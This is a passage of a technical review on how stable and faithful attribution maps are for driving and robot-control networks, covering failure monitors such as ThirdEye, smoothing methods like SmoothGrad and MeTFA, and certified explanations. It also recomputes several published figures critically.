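The driving studies are similar. *JMT-YOLO* (2026) has Grad-CAM examples from Foggy Cityscapes, a set of street photographs with artificial fog. In one, the ordinary detector's map spreads from a lorry to the building behind it and is weak on a distant car, while the map from a detector trained on partly masked pictures is more compact. The two maps come from different networks, so both may be correct. *LEAD-YOLO* compares heat maps from sunny, rainy and night-time roads by eye. *Explaining Bounding Boxes in Deep Object Detectors Using Post Hoc Methods* defends visual and subjective evaluation as the main approach, but adds a numerical measure to guard against bias.

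In *BSS-YOLO*, which describes a peach detector, the Grad-CAM++ maps stay concentrated around the fruit in simulated fog and rain. But the software had rescaled the maps within the detected boxes, so they were likely to look concentrated there in any weather. The paper presents them as illustrations, not as independent evidence of robustness. *Object Detection Networks and Their Interpretability in Rain, Fog, and Snow Scenarios* (Jiang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) analyses the shapes of learned activation functions rather than attribution maps, although its title may suggest otherwise.

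*Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts* (Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports scores for new datasets, blur, noise and rotation, but not for weather. It tests methods that build an explanation by choosing the most informative patches one at a time. When a bird classifier was shown bird photographs from a different dataset, the insertion score of an existing method fell from 0.725 to 0.523. For GroundingDINO, a detector that finds objects named in text, the score fell from 0.351 to 0.044 on blurred, rotated and otherwise altered pictures.

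Those falls probably come more from the networks than from the explanations. The deletion scores, for which lower is better, also fell, from 0.027 to 0.017 for the birds and from 0.073 to 0.030 for the detector. Worse explanations alone would have lowered the insertion scores but raised the deletion scores, while a general loss of confidence lowers both. Dividing each score by the network's output on the complete picture would remove much of this effect.

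ACDC already has the images for a better test, with a roughly matching clear view for each of its real fog, rain, snow and night photographs. Night would be a good starting point, because *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) compared detection in clear, foggy, rainy and night-time driving scenes and found it least stable at night. To add attributions, one could pick parked cars and other fixed objects visible in both views, explain the same object in each, and align the maps before scoring them. D-RISE can explain a box that the user supplies, so it could be used to study cars that the detector misses in the dark. It uses random masks, so each map would need repeat runs.

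## Results for driving and robot-control networks

A control network, unlike a classifier, usually outputs a continuous value with no confidence value, so it can lose evidence without any visible change in the action. Suppose that on a straight road the painted line on the left contributes 4 degrees of steering to the right and the line on the right contributes 4 degrees to the left, so the car goes straight. At dusk both lines fade, and each contribution drops to 2 degrees. The steering angle is still zero, although the network has lost half its evidence. Unscaled SHAP values would show the drop, but a heat map rescaled to its peak would look the same as before.

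Errors also accumulate, unlike in the classification of separate photographs, because a steering error moves the car and so changes what the camera records next. Some robot controllers store a memory of earlier images. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out that a disturbed image can corrupt this stored state and, through it, later actions. The same clear frame can therefore produce a different action and attribution depending on what came before it, so a fair comparison has to give the controller the same history both times.

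*Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses* (2024) uses SSIM to compare driving networks' maps with and without Gaussian noise, and separately measures how often the networks crash in a simulator. A complete drive is needed to find out whether the car gets into trouble, because paired images can only show that a disturbance such as fog changed the map.

Video also allows a stability test without editing any images. At 30 miles per hour and 15 frames a second, a car moves about 0.9 metres between frames, so consecutive attributions should usually be similar. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) argues that this matters because passengers will lose trust in the car if they see completely different explanations within a few seconds, with no obvious change outside. The results need careful interpretation because objects shift between frames, methods such as LIME vary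 between runs even on the same input, and a pedestrian stepping off the kerb should change the map immediately.

### Robots that use lidar and joint sensors

Remman and Lekkas (2024), in *Using Shapley Additive Explanations to Explain a Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent*, applied SHAP to the controller of a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot that navigates by lidar. Lidar uses laser beams to measure the distance to surrounding objects. The controller had learned by trial and error guided by a reward (reinforcement learning). Remman and Lekkas grouped neighbouring laser points into clusters and coloured each cluster by its average SHAP value.

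Many of the robot's decisions made sense to a person. For example, an obstacle on the left contributed to a right turn. But the controller also used readings with no obvious relevance, and Remman and Lekkas suggest that it may have overfitted to its training map. Driving the robot through new rooms would test this. If the controller had learned to turn whenever a certain distant wall came into range, a similar wall in a new room would send the robot the wrong way. That wall would still get a high SHAP value, so the attribution would be stable because the controller had overfitted.

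Averaging SHAP values over a cluster of beams can also hide changes. If two beams in a cluster have values of 0.3 and −0.3, their average is zero, the same as for two beams that the controller ignores. A comparison between rooms should therefore keep the values for individual beams.

Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues, in *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*, studied six simulated control tasks, including a lunar lander, a swimmer and several legged robots. The controllers used 8 to 27 measurements, such as joint angles and speeds, rather than images. In the swimmer, which moves by turning two rotors, the SHAP value of one speed measurement swung from strongly positive to strongly negative within a few time steps. This swing may not mean that the measurement's role had suddenly changed.

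Engelhardt and colleagues warn that a jump in SHAP values doesn't necessarily mean the measurements' shares of the action have changed. SHAP values sum to the action minus the average action, so when the action jumps, they must jump too. Suppose the average torque is 0 and two measurements always account for 60% and 40% of the torque. When the torque is 1, their SHAP values are 0.6 and 0.4. When it reverses to −1, they become −0.6 and −0.4. The correlation between the two attributions is −1, the worst possible score, although the shares are the same. Plotting the action beside the SHAP values avoids this mistake. Dividing the SHAP values by the action also works, except when the action is close to its average and the shares become meaningless.

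Some of the variation in a SHAP plot comes from the baseline. Engelhardt and colleagues filled in hidden measurements with values from the robot's earlier runs, and measured how the error fell as they used more of these background samples. For the lunar lander, their fitted curves give an error of about 0.046 with 100 randomly chosen samples and about 0.012 with 100 cluster centres, in units of the standard deviation of the action. A change in SHAP values smaller than the error for the baseline used may not reflect any change in the robot or its surroundings.

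They also tested whether the robot needed the measurements with high SHAP values. They replaced one measurement at a time with its average and recorded how well the robot then performed. For the swimmer, the correlation between average SHAP importance and performance was −0.91, so replacing a more important measurement usually reduced performance more. The correlation was −0.04 for the hopper, a one-legged robot, which failed when almost any measurement was replaced, including those with low SHAP values.

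The hopper can fall over and the swimmer can't, which probably explains much of the difference. SHAP scores each measurement by its effect on the current action, but a small error in one action can start a fall that no later action can prevent. A similarity score that counts only the highest-ranked measurements could therefore miss the most important change.

### Camera-guided robots in altered scenes

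Sun, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots against plain backgrounds and tested them against distracting video backgrounds. They compared their method, SCPL, with two earlier methods, SVEA and SGQN. In the altered scenes, they measured how well the most highlighted pixels matched the pixels relevant to the task. The F1 score combines the precision and recall of that match. The return is the robot's total reward, averaged over five tasks.

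| Method | AUC of the map | F1 of the map | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEA | 0.833 | 0.462 | 467 |
| SGQN | 0.862 | 0.463 | 747 |
| SCPL | 0.908 | 0.566 | 853 |

SCPL has the best maps and the best performance. SGQN's return was 60% higher than SVEA's, but its F1 score was almost the same. Either the maps didn't show most of what had improved, or SGQN's network used the same pixels better. Three methods are too few to establish how closely map quality follows performance.

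These maps show which pixels affected the network's estimate of future reward. A separate network chooses the action, so the maps do not directly explain that choice. Sun and colleagues computed them with guided backpropagation, whose maps depended only weakly on the network in earlier tests. The differences between the three rows suggest that some dependence remains, but randomising the weights would be a better check.

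In the driving simulator CARLA, cars were trained in clear weather at noon and scored by how far they drove without a collision. The SCPL car averaged 643 in its training conditions, 442 in hard rain at noon and 271 on a wet road at sunset, so low light was apparently harder for it than rain. The maps were scored only on the robot tasks, so the driving results don't show whether the maps also changed at sunset.

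Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Visual Domain Robustness in Behaviour Cloning via Saliency-Guided Augmentation*, studied robot arms that learn by imitating human demonstrations. They used attribution maps during training to decide which parts of each picture to alter. They measured how far the tested robot's success rate in altered scenes fell below a standard robot's success rate in familiar scenes, so a smaller gap is better.

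| Training | Gap with new backgrounds | Gap with distracting objects |
|---|---|---|
| Random cropping only | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Replace everything outside the highlighted region | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| Blend the whole picture with an unrelated one | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Blend each pixel according to the map | 0.13 | 0.06 |

Keeping the highlighted region intact and replacing the rest nearly solved the problem of distracting objects. But with new backgrounds, this method did much worse than blending the whole picture, which uses no map. Zhuang and colleagues explain that because the highlighted region stays the same, the robot is never trained on changes there. A new tabletop changes the edges and colours around an object even if the object is the same. A map that highlights the right object is therefore weak evidence that the robot will cope with a new background.

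### New roads and new terrain

*Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering* (Mehraban, Glaser and colleagues, 2025) studies a change from American roads to Australian ones, where cars drive on the left. Mehraban and colleagues trained PilotNet, NVIDIA's steering network, in four ways and tested each version on Australian highways. They used integrated gradients to measure how much of the attribution was left of the lane, inside it and right of it.

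| Training data | Left | Centre | Right | Steering error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 25% | 42% | 33% | 18.5° |
| Mirrored American | 75% | 21% | 4% | 30.5° |
| American, then Australian | 41% | 48% | 10% | 2.0° |
| Mirrored American, then Australian | 53% | 27% | 19% | 1.9° |

Mehraban and colleagues interpret the larger left-hand share in the last row as successful adaptation. But the network with by far the largest left-hand share steers worst, and a second architecture, ResNet, showed the same pattern. The three regions also differ in size, and even a uniform map would put more attribution in a larger region, so any comparison of the shares needs to account for area.

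The poor result for mirrored data may be due to steering angles that were not reversed. Mirroring an image turns a left bend into a right bend, so the steering angle must change sign too. The paper describes mirroring the images but does not mention reversing the angles. If they were not reversed, the network learned to steer the wrong way, which would fit the negative relation between its predictions and the correct angles. Mehraban and colleagues instead attribute the result to reversed road signs and other asymmetric details.

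The study compares four networks on one set of roads. A test of stability would compare a single network's maps on American and Australian roads, with two sets of American roads as a control for ordinary variation.

A change of terrain can also remove the cue a network relies on. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) shows maps in which PilotNet relies on the boundary between grass and pavement. A dirt track may have no such boundary, so the network would have to use another cue or fail, and a faithful map would change in either case. The CARLA tests on slippery roads and the SHAP study of legged robots are relevant, but neither compares attributions across types of ground.

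The right way to compare a legged robot's explanations across terrains depends on its sensors. If the controller receives only the current joint angles and speeds, identical readings on grass and concrete give identical actions and identical exact SHAP values. Terrain can affect the attributions only by changing which readings occur, so a useful test would compare attributions over whole runs. Comparing matched readings would make the explanation look perfectly stable. If the robot has a camera, the attributions can differ for the same posture because the camera image shows the ground, so comparing matched postures makes sense.

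### Using changed maps as an alarm

A car could use unusual attributions as a warning if they precede crashes. *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) trained a second network to predict the size of PilotNet's steering errors. That network predicted the errors better from attribution maps than from the camera images. This is fairly direct evidence that the maps contain information about errors, because the second network had to separate frames with large errors from frames with small ones.

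That approach needs examples of errors to learn from, but the alarm in *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) needs only recordings of normal driving. It monitors DAVE-2, the steering network that NVIDIA later called PilotNet.

1. For every frame, compute a SmoothGrad map.
2. Reduce the map to a single score.
3. Take the highest score in each window of about one second.
4. Fit a gamma distribution, a standard curve for positive numbers, to the window scores from normal sunny driving, and set the threshold at its 95th percentile.
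5. Sound the alarm when a later window exceeds the threshold.

Stocco and colleagues tried three scores. The *average* score is the mean brightness of the map, on the assumption that attribution scatters when the network is in difficulty. For the *reconstruction* score, a small network learns to compress and rebuild maps from normal driving, and the score is its error on a new map. The *frame-to-frame* score compares the map $h_t$ with the previous one:

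$$\text{score}_t=\frac{1}{WHC}\sum_{i,j,c}\bigl(h_t[i,j,c]-h_{t-1}[i,j,c]\bigr),$$

where $W$, $H$ and $C$ are the width, height and number of colour channels.

In this formula as printed, increases and decreases cancel, so the score measures only the change in the map's average brightness. If a bright spot jumps from the kerb to the sky and keeps its brightness, the score is zero. The gamma distribution requires positive scores, so the software presumably takes an absolute value. Taking it for each pixel would detect the jump, but taking it after the sum would not. Readers need to know which the software does before they can interpret the score as a measure of stability.

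The tests used the Udacity driving simulator and a network trained in sunshine. The network drove 21 laps in extreme conditions, which combined night, rain, snow and fog with large changes of light, and 30 laps in rain, fog or snow at ten strengths without those changes. Deliberately faulty versions of the network drove another 20 laps in sunshine. There were 349 failures in the 71 laps, and the alarm had to sound one, two or three seconds before each. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels about 40 metres in three seconds.

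Recall is the share of failures that the alarm caught, and precision is the share of alarms that were correct. The study combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ into $F_3=10PR/(9P+R)$, which gives more weight to recall because a missed failure is worse than a false alarm. The comparison is with SelfOracle, which scores how unusual the camera image looks and ignores the steering network. These are the results for the extreme conditions, in per cent:

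| Score | Precision | Recall | Published $F_3$ | $F_3$ from the first two columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 39 | 90 | 81 | 80 |
| Frame-to-frame | 30 | 100 | 80 | 81 |
| Reconstruction | 27 | 89 | 79 | 72 |
| SelfOracle | 23 | 87 | 33 | 68 |

The frame-to-frame score detected every failure. But its advantage over SelfOracle is much smaller than the published $F_3$ values indicate, because SelfOracle's precision of 23 and recall of 87 give an $F_3$ of 68, not 33. Averaging over several weather conditions could lower the published value only if SelfOracle's results were extremely uneven. Averaging can't explain the published $F_3$ for the reconstruction score, because the mean of several $F_3$ values is never higher than the $F_3$ of the mean precision and recall.

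The false alarms would also be hard to tolerate. With a threshold at the 95th percentile, about one normal window in 20 sets off the alarm, or roughly three false alarms a minute in good weather.

A more basic problem is that Stocco and colleagues counted false alarms only on the sunny laps with the healthy network. An alarm that sounded continuously in fog would have caught every failure in fog without lowering precision. The perfect recall may therefore mean only that maps in fog differ from maps in sunshine. The same applies to the faulty networks, whose maps may differ from the healthy network's throughout the lap.

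The timing of the alarms fits this explanation. In the extreme conditions, the frame-to-frame score had a recall of 100% at one, two and three seconds before a failure, whereas a sign of approaching trouble would normally become clearer closer to the event. Stocco and colleagues suggest that the faulty networks are uncertain all the time. However, they give one example in which the score spikes a few seconds before a car misses a bend, as a useful warning would. Comparing the windows before failures in the foggy laps with the windows from those laps in which the car stayed on the road could show whether such spikes are typical.

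### A second test of ThirdEye

Two of the original researchers took part in a later comparison, *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024), which used recordings from the earlier study to test ThirdEye and SelfOracle against *deep ensembles*. An ensemble is a set of networks trained for the same task from different random starting points. When their steering angles disagree, the image is probably unlike the training data. The table gives $F_3$, averaged over the three warning times.

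| Monitor | Extreme conditions | Milder weather | Faulty networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye | 66 | 47 | 84 |
| SelfOracle | 92 | 76 | 57 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 87 | 89 | 93 |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100 | 90 | 93 |

In bad weather, SelfOracle, which uses only the image, outperforms ThirdEye, which uses attributions, reversing the original study's ranking. This is partly due to the threshold, because Grewal and colleagues reported each monitor at its best setting, the 99th percentile for SelfOracle and the 95th for ThirdEye. They also matched the windows to each recording's frame rate. The result depends too much on these choices to be a good basis for preferring either monitor.

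ThirdEye still does better than SelfOracle on the faulty networks. This is expected, because ThirdEye's attributions depend on the network, while a sunny image looks normal however badly the network processes it. The ensembles do better still, even though Grewal and colleagues had to train them separately from the networks driving the car. The images recorded before those failures must therefore have contained some warning signs themselves, perhaps because the car was already drifting out of its lane.

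ThirdEye was also the slowest monitor. Grewal and colleagues found it 105 times slower than deep ensembles, and an ensemble of five networks took 2.5 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor. If the 105 refers to that ensemble, ThirdEye needed about a quarter of a second per image. Most of ThirdEye's running time goes to computing the maps. Grewal and colleagues counted false alarms on sunny laps, as the original study did, so their comparison doesn't show whether any of the monitors can separate dangerous fog from fog that the car can handle.

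ThirdEye uses only SmoothGrad, and Stocco and colleagues acknowledge that other methods might give different results. They rejected Grad-CAM, saying that it does not work for networks with continuous outputs. It does work if the negative contributions are kept, so the two methods could be compared on the same recordings. Some more recent work does not use attributions. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, predicts a road-mapping network's errors directly from its internal features.

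### When a driving model changes its stated reasons

Some newer driving models write a short reason for each decision. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) tested one of them, the 10-billion-parameter Alpamayo R1. From camera images and the car's recent motion, the model generates a sentence, for example about slowing for the vehicle ahead, and a path of 64 points covering the next 6.4 seconds. The sentence isn't an attribution, because it is part of the model's output and may not describe the evidence the model used. But like ThirdEye, the study tests whether a changed explanation is a sign of trouble.

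Priyadershi and Frtunikj altered 1,996 driving scenes in eight ways, using noise, artificial fog, darkening and brightening, and compared the reason and path produced for each altered scene with those for the clean scene. They counted a reason as changed if even one word differed. The path moved by an average of 21.8 metres in the 5,443 cases where the reason changed and 4.1 metres in the 10,525 cases where it stayed the same.

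The study calculates these distances by squaring the distance at each of the path's 64 points, adding the squares and taking the square root, so they are larger than the typical distance between the paths. They can't be averages over the points, because the altered paths were on average only 2.0 to 2.3 metres from the path the car really took. Dividing by $\sqrt{64}=8$ gives a typical distance per point of 2.7 metres when the reason changed and 0.5 metres when it did not. The study treats any movement of more than 5 metres as unsafe and describes it as enough to cross several lanes at motorway speed. Divided by 8, 5 metres is about 0.6 metres per point. If the gap grew with the square of time, as it would under a constant steering error, it would reach about 1.4 metres at the end of the path, which is less than one lane.

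| Alteration | Reason changed | Path moved over 5 m | Increase in error | Correlation within the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak noise | 18% | 19% | 0.01 m | 0.64 |
| Light fog | 17% | 18% | 0.06 m | 0.64 |
| Heavy fog | 34% | 47% | 0.09 m | 0.50 |
| Darkness | 39% | 52% | 0.05 m | 0.48 |
| Strongest noise | 53% | 71% | 0.30 m | 0.38 |

The study reports two correlations between changed reasons and movement of the path. The first, 0.99, compares eight averages, one for each alteration. The second, 0.53, compares individual scenes, so whether the reason changed accounts for about 28% of the variation in how far the path moved. Averages can correlate more strongly than individual scenes. For example, if weak noise changed the reason in 20% of scenes and moved every path by 5 metres, while strong noise changed it in 50% and moved every path by 20 metres, the averages would correlate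 perfectly. Yet within either condition, paths would move equally far whether or not the reason changed.

An alarm in a car has to judge one scene at a time, so 0.53 is the relevant figure, and the correlations within each condition are even more relevant. Those correlations are all clearly above zero, so the link isn't only a by-product of stronger alterations having more effect. But it is weakest under the strongest noise, where a warning would be most useful.

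A path can also change without getting worse. In darkness, 39% of the reasons changed and more than half of the paths moved by over 5 metres, but the average error rose by only 0.05 metres, which could be chance. Priyadershi and Frtunikj see this as an early warning of harm to the path. It could equally mean that the model had several acceptable options, such as following the car ahead or easing off slightly, and switched between them. Reporting the error separately for changed and unchanged reasons would help to show which interpretation is right.

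Some of the switching may be random, because the model chooses its words partly at random. Priyadershi and Frtunikj used the same random seed for the clean and altered versions and conclude that randomness played no part. However, if slight noise changes one word, the remaining random draws apply to a different sentence, and the two outputs can diverge. Running the clean scenes again with other seeds would show how often the reason and the path change when the image stays the same.

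Their test of image filters also hints at this. Filtering the altered images reduced the path's movement by 9.8 metres where it had been over 30 metres, and increased it by 7.9 metres where it had been under 10 metres. They suggest that smoothing harms images with only mild damage. But when chance plays a part, extreme results tend to be less extreme the second time, which alone would produce changes in both directions.

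When a change in the model's reason was used as an alarm, it caught 65% of the cases in which the path moved by more than 5 metres and went off in 10% of the others. This alarm can't yet work on the road because it needs a clean copy of the same scene. Priyadershi and Frtunikj propose comparing the reasons for consecutive frames instead, but the model takes 8 to 15 seconds per frame on a single data-centre processor. A car at 30 miles per hour travels 107 to 201 metres in that time.

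## Making attributions steadier, and what can be certified

If attribution maps change too much, an engineer can draw more samples, average over noisy copies of the image, or retrain the network. Each remedy addresses a different source of change, so it makes sense to measure how well repeated runs agree and run a deletion test before choosing one. Drawing more samples can't steady Grad-CAM maps, which are deterministic. No remedy should suppress a change in the map that correctly reflects a change in the evidence the network uses.

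### More samples and fixed seeds

The random error in a LIME or sampled SHAP score shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of masked copies, so halving the error takes four times as many copies. If a LIME score has a standard deviation of 0.04 with 1,000 copies, it takes 4,000 to reach 0.02 and 16,000 to reach 0.01. Going from 1,000 to 4,000 copies would make the order of the two superpixels discussed earlier, with true scores of 0.30 and 0.26, reliable. Under the simple error model used earlier, it would also raise a repeat-run correlation of 0.80 to 0.94. Each copy requires one run of the network, so using more copies is more practical when studying a recorded drive than in a moving car.

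Fixing the random seed takes no extra computation and makes an attribution map repeatable, but it hides the sampling error without reducing it. Even with the same seed, LIME may mask a clear image and a foggy one differently, because it makes a random choice for each superpixel and fog can change the number of superpixels.

Two variants of LIME from 2021 help choose the number of copies. BayesLIME replaces LIME's linear regression with a Bayesian one, which gives each score a range of plausible values. It also estimates how many more copies would narrow that range to a chosen width. S-LIME tests whether a fresh set of copies would probably select the same features, and adds copies until it would. Either could be useful in weather tests, because a foggy picture may need more copies than a clear one. But both address only sampling error, so a narrow range around a score doesn't rule out error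 from the superpixel boundaries or the filling.

A precise score can also be wrong. Sarpong and Commey describe earlier work in which researchers trained models that discriminated on real data but received innocuous explanations from LIME and Kernel SHAP. Such a model can behave well on the artificial inputs these methods use, in which case more samples only make the misleading explanation more repeatable.

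### Averaging over noisy copies

If small changes in the input move the map, one can average the map over a neighbourhood of the input. SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds random noise to the image $N$ times, computes the gradient for each copy, and averages the results:

$$\hat e(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e(x+\varepsilon_i),\qquad \varepsilon_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

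The gradient of $\max(x_1,x_2)$ jumped from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$ between the inputs $(1.00,0.99)$ and $(0.99,1.00)$. Averaged over unlimited copies with noise of $\sigma=0.1$, SmoothGrad gives $(0.53,0.47)$ and $(0.47,0.53)$ at these inputs, which reduces the change in attribution per unit change in the input from 100 to about 6.

With ten copies, however, each score has a random error of about 0.16, nearly three times the difference that SmoothGrad is supposed to measure. Reducing that error to 0.01 takes about 2,500 copies. A SmoothGrad study therefore needs repeat runs as much as a LIME study does.

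MeTFA (Median Test for Feature Attribution), which Gan and colleagues proposed in 2022, works with any attribution method and replaces the plain average with a statistical test:

1. Make $N$ noisy copies of the image, ten by default.
2. Explain each copy with the chosen method, which gives every pixel $N$ scores between 0 and 1.
3. To classify a pixel as important or unimportant, count how many of its scores exceed a threshold $h$. If the true median equals $h$, each score has an even chance of exceeding it, so the count follows the same distribution as heads in $N$ coin tosses.
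4. To produce a smoothed map, sort each pixel's scores and average only those inside a confidence interval for the median.

With ten copies and a 5% significance level, a pixel counts as important only if at least nine of its scores exceed the threshold. The cutoff is nine because ten tosses of a fair coin give eight or more heads 5.5% of the time and nine or more 1.1% of the time. For the smoothed map, the published formula averages the second- to eighth-lowest scores, so a single extreme score has little effect.

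MeTFA cut the spread of the scores by roughly half or more for several methods. For RISE, which uses random masks, the average standard deviation on a DenseNet classifier fell from 0.116 to about 0.050. With 50 copies, the spread for plain gradients on a ResNet-50 fell to about 26% of its original value. Most of that reduction came from averaging, since SmoothGrad with the same copies would have reached about 28%. Score-CAM was already steady and changed little.

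The RISE comparison favours MeTFA because MeTFA used ten times as many network runs. Plain RISE used 1,000 masks, whereas MeTFA combined ten RISE maps with 1,000 masks each. If all the variation came from the masks, running plain RISE with 10,000 masks would cut the spread by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, to 0.037. The spread of plain RISE was also similar under all three kinds of noise that Gan and colleagues tried, as one would expect if the masks caused most of it.

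MeTFA slightly reduced faithfulness on the original images for two of the three methods tested. The insertion score minus the deletion score fell from 0.401 to 0.374 for RISE and from 0.466 to 0.433 for Score-CAM, but rose from 0.236 to 0.277 for IGOS, a method that searches for a small sufficient region. On noisy images, the same measure more than doubled for RISE, from 0.378 to 0.846. That gain is hard to interpret because the scores are divided by the network's output on the complete noisy image. MeTFA's average insertion score for RISE was 1.30, so partly restored images often produced a higher output than complete ones. Images on which noise had almost wiped out the original label may therefore dominate the average.

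Gan and colleagues also used MeTFA on a network that labels every pixel of a street photograph, to find which surroundings the network needed to recognise an object. Their test discarded 98% of the highlighted surroundings for trees and 92% for cars, but only 60% for riders, whose bicycles are useful evidence. The faithfulness score stayed above 99%. An engineer could use the test to remove speckle from a map before looking for background cues.

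None of this necessarily helps against fog or darkness, because independent pixel noise largely cancels over a patch. If each pixel's noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the average brightness of a 16-by-16 patch has a standard deviation of only $0.1/16\approx0.006$. Fog that lightens the patch by 0.2 shifts that average 32 times as far, so practically none of the noisy copies resembles a foggy scene. Even the "brightness" noise in the MeTFA tests multiplied each pixel by its own random factor, which produces grain rather than a change of exposure.

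With a simulator, one could instead average the maps from clear and foggy versions of the same view. Both pictures would then get the same map, so the explanation would be perfectly steady, but it could be wrong. In the earlier Grad-CAM example, the clear map was $(2.0, 0.5, 0.2, 0.6)$ and the foggy one was $(0.5, 0.125, 0.2, 0.6)$. Their average is about $(1.25, 0.31, 0.2, 0.6)$, which peaks at the top left even though the network relied most on the bottom right in fog.

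### Changing the network

A gradient changes quickly where the network's output is sharply curved, so another option is to train a network with less curvature. Mehrpanah and colleagues compared several ways to do this in May 2026 on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. Their sensitivity score is the largest change in the gradient map's direction that a search could find. It runs from 0 for no change to 2 for a complete reversal, and a score of 0.61 corresponds to a turn of about 36 degrees.

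| Training | ResNet-50: accuracy / sensitivity | Transformer: accuracy / sensitivity | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% / 0.61 | 67% / 0.11 | Baseline |
| Smoother activations from the start | 75% / 0.10 | 63% / 0.07 | About the same |
| Smoother activations added afterwards | 10% / 0.00 | 59% / 0.06 | About the same |
| Curvature penalty | 84% / 0.11 | 74% / 0.08 | About 4 times |
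| Adversarial training | 78% / 0.21 | 68% / 0.08 | An extra backward pass |
| Large learning rate | 83% / 0.10 | 73% / 0.07 | About the same |

The third row shows the risk of choosing a network by the stability of its maps. Replacing ReLU with a smoother function after training made the ResNet's gradients almost perfectly steady, but its accuracy dropped to 10%, which is chance for ten classes.

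Mehrpanah and colleagues favour the last row, which they call implicit regularization. The learning rate $\eta$ sets how far each training step moves the network's weights. For a single weight $w$, measured from the minimum of an error curve with curvature $c$, each step changes $w$ to $(1-\eta c)w$. The weight settles only if $\eta c<2$, so raising the learning rate lowers the maximum curvature, $2/\eta$, at which it can settle.

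This limits curvature with respect to the weights, but the stability of a gradient map depends on curvature with respect to the pixels. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove a link between the two under several assumptions. One is that a ratio of signal strength to input sensitivity, summed over the layers, doesn't fall as the learning rate rises. They checked this only on a small network that classifies digits.

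The improvement may also be smaller in practice than in the table. The researchers set the ordinary learning rate low enough for all the competing methods to train, so an engineer who has already raised the rate as far as training allows may already have much of the benefit. Transformers became unstable at a uniformly high rate, so the researchers trained the final layer at a tenth of the rate used for the rest.

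For Grad-CAM on the ResNet, the large learning rate reduced sensitivity to deliberate attacks from 0.22 to 0.05. Sensitivity to random noise was already low with ordinary training, at 0.01, and was 0.05 with the large rate. These results therefore don't show that a large learning rate makes Grad-CAM steadier under camera noise, and it may not steady a transformer's attention maps either.

Training can also target the evidence directly. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, a preprint from July 2026, does this for geometric changes such as mirroring. The method splits a picture into 16 regions and, at each step, reveals the one that best supports the label, stopping when the label's score reaches 0.7. Training then penalises the network unless the corresponding regions of the transformed picture rank highest in the same order. The penalty applies only to confident, correct predictions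 that need a fairly small part of the picture, so that training doesn't reinforce bad evidence.

This method measures how the output responds to visible regions, whereas Zhang and colleagues and Li and colleagues trained on Grad-CAM maps. On a vision transformer, the insertion score rose from 0.450 to 0.684 and the deletion score fell from 0.136 to 0.052, both improvements. Accuracy fell from 93.60% to 93.32%, and training time per pass through ImageNet rose from 2.6 to 5.4 hours.

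The rise in stability for mirrored pictures mentioned earlier, from 0.14 to 0.27, is less convincing. The score measures how much the selected regions overlap before and after mirroring, with a penalty when together they cover more than two-thirds of the picture. Before the new training, the selected regions covered 55% of the picture on average. If every region were that size, a score of 0.14 would correspond to an overlap of 0.51 before the penalty, though large regions also overlap more by chance. After the training, the average region covered 31%, and two regions of that size cannot trigger the penalty. The score may therefore have risen because the regions shrank rather than because they agreed better. The researchers tested accuracy under artificial weather, but not whether the maps stayed steady in it.

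### Certified maps

A stability test tries only some alterations, so it can miss a worse one. A *certificate* is a proof that covers every alteration within a stated limit. Lin and colleagues' bound for SHAP is a certificate, but it needs a Lipschitz constant that is hard to compute for a large network. *Randomized smoothing* avoids that computation by certifying a majority vote over noisy copies of the input.

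Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, apply this to individual pixels:

1. Make 100 copies of the image, adding noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma=0.15$.
2. Compute a map for each copy and mark its top $K$ per cent of pixels as important.
3. For each pixel, test whether it would be important in more than a share $\tau=0.75$ of all possible noisy copies, or unimportant in more than that share.
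4. Certify the pixels that pass, and leave the rest undecided.

If a pixel passes, its classification by this vote can't change for any alteration of the image smaller than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)=0.15\times0.674\approx0.10,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution and the distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between images. Since the vote uses a sample, the guarantee has a small chance of failing, which they set at 0.001.

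Anani and colleagues tested 12 methods, including Grad-CAM but not LIME or SHAP, on five ImageNet networks. RISE and layer-wise relevance propagation gave the best balance of certified pixels, correct location and faithfulness. In the last layer of a ResNet-18, Grad-CAM++ had more certified pixels than Grad-CAM, which is consistent with Grad-CAM++ being more stable under blur and noise. Plain gradients and Guided Backprop had the most certified pixels in that layer, but only because their maps were nearly constant grids. In a test with four pictures joined together, those maps located the right picture no better than chance.

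The certificate covers only extremely small changes. Brightening every pixel of a 224-by-224 colour image by one level out of 255 moves the image a distance of about 1.5, or 15 times the certified radius. The largest radius in the study, 0.22, is also far too small to cover this change, or even a single pixel turning from black to white, which is a distance of 1.7.

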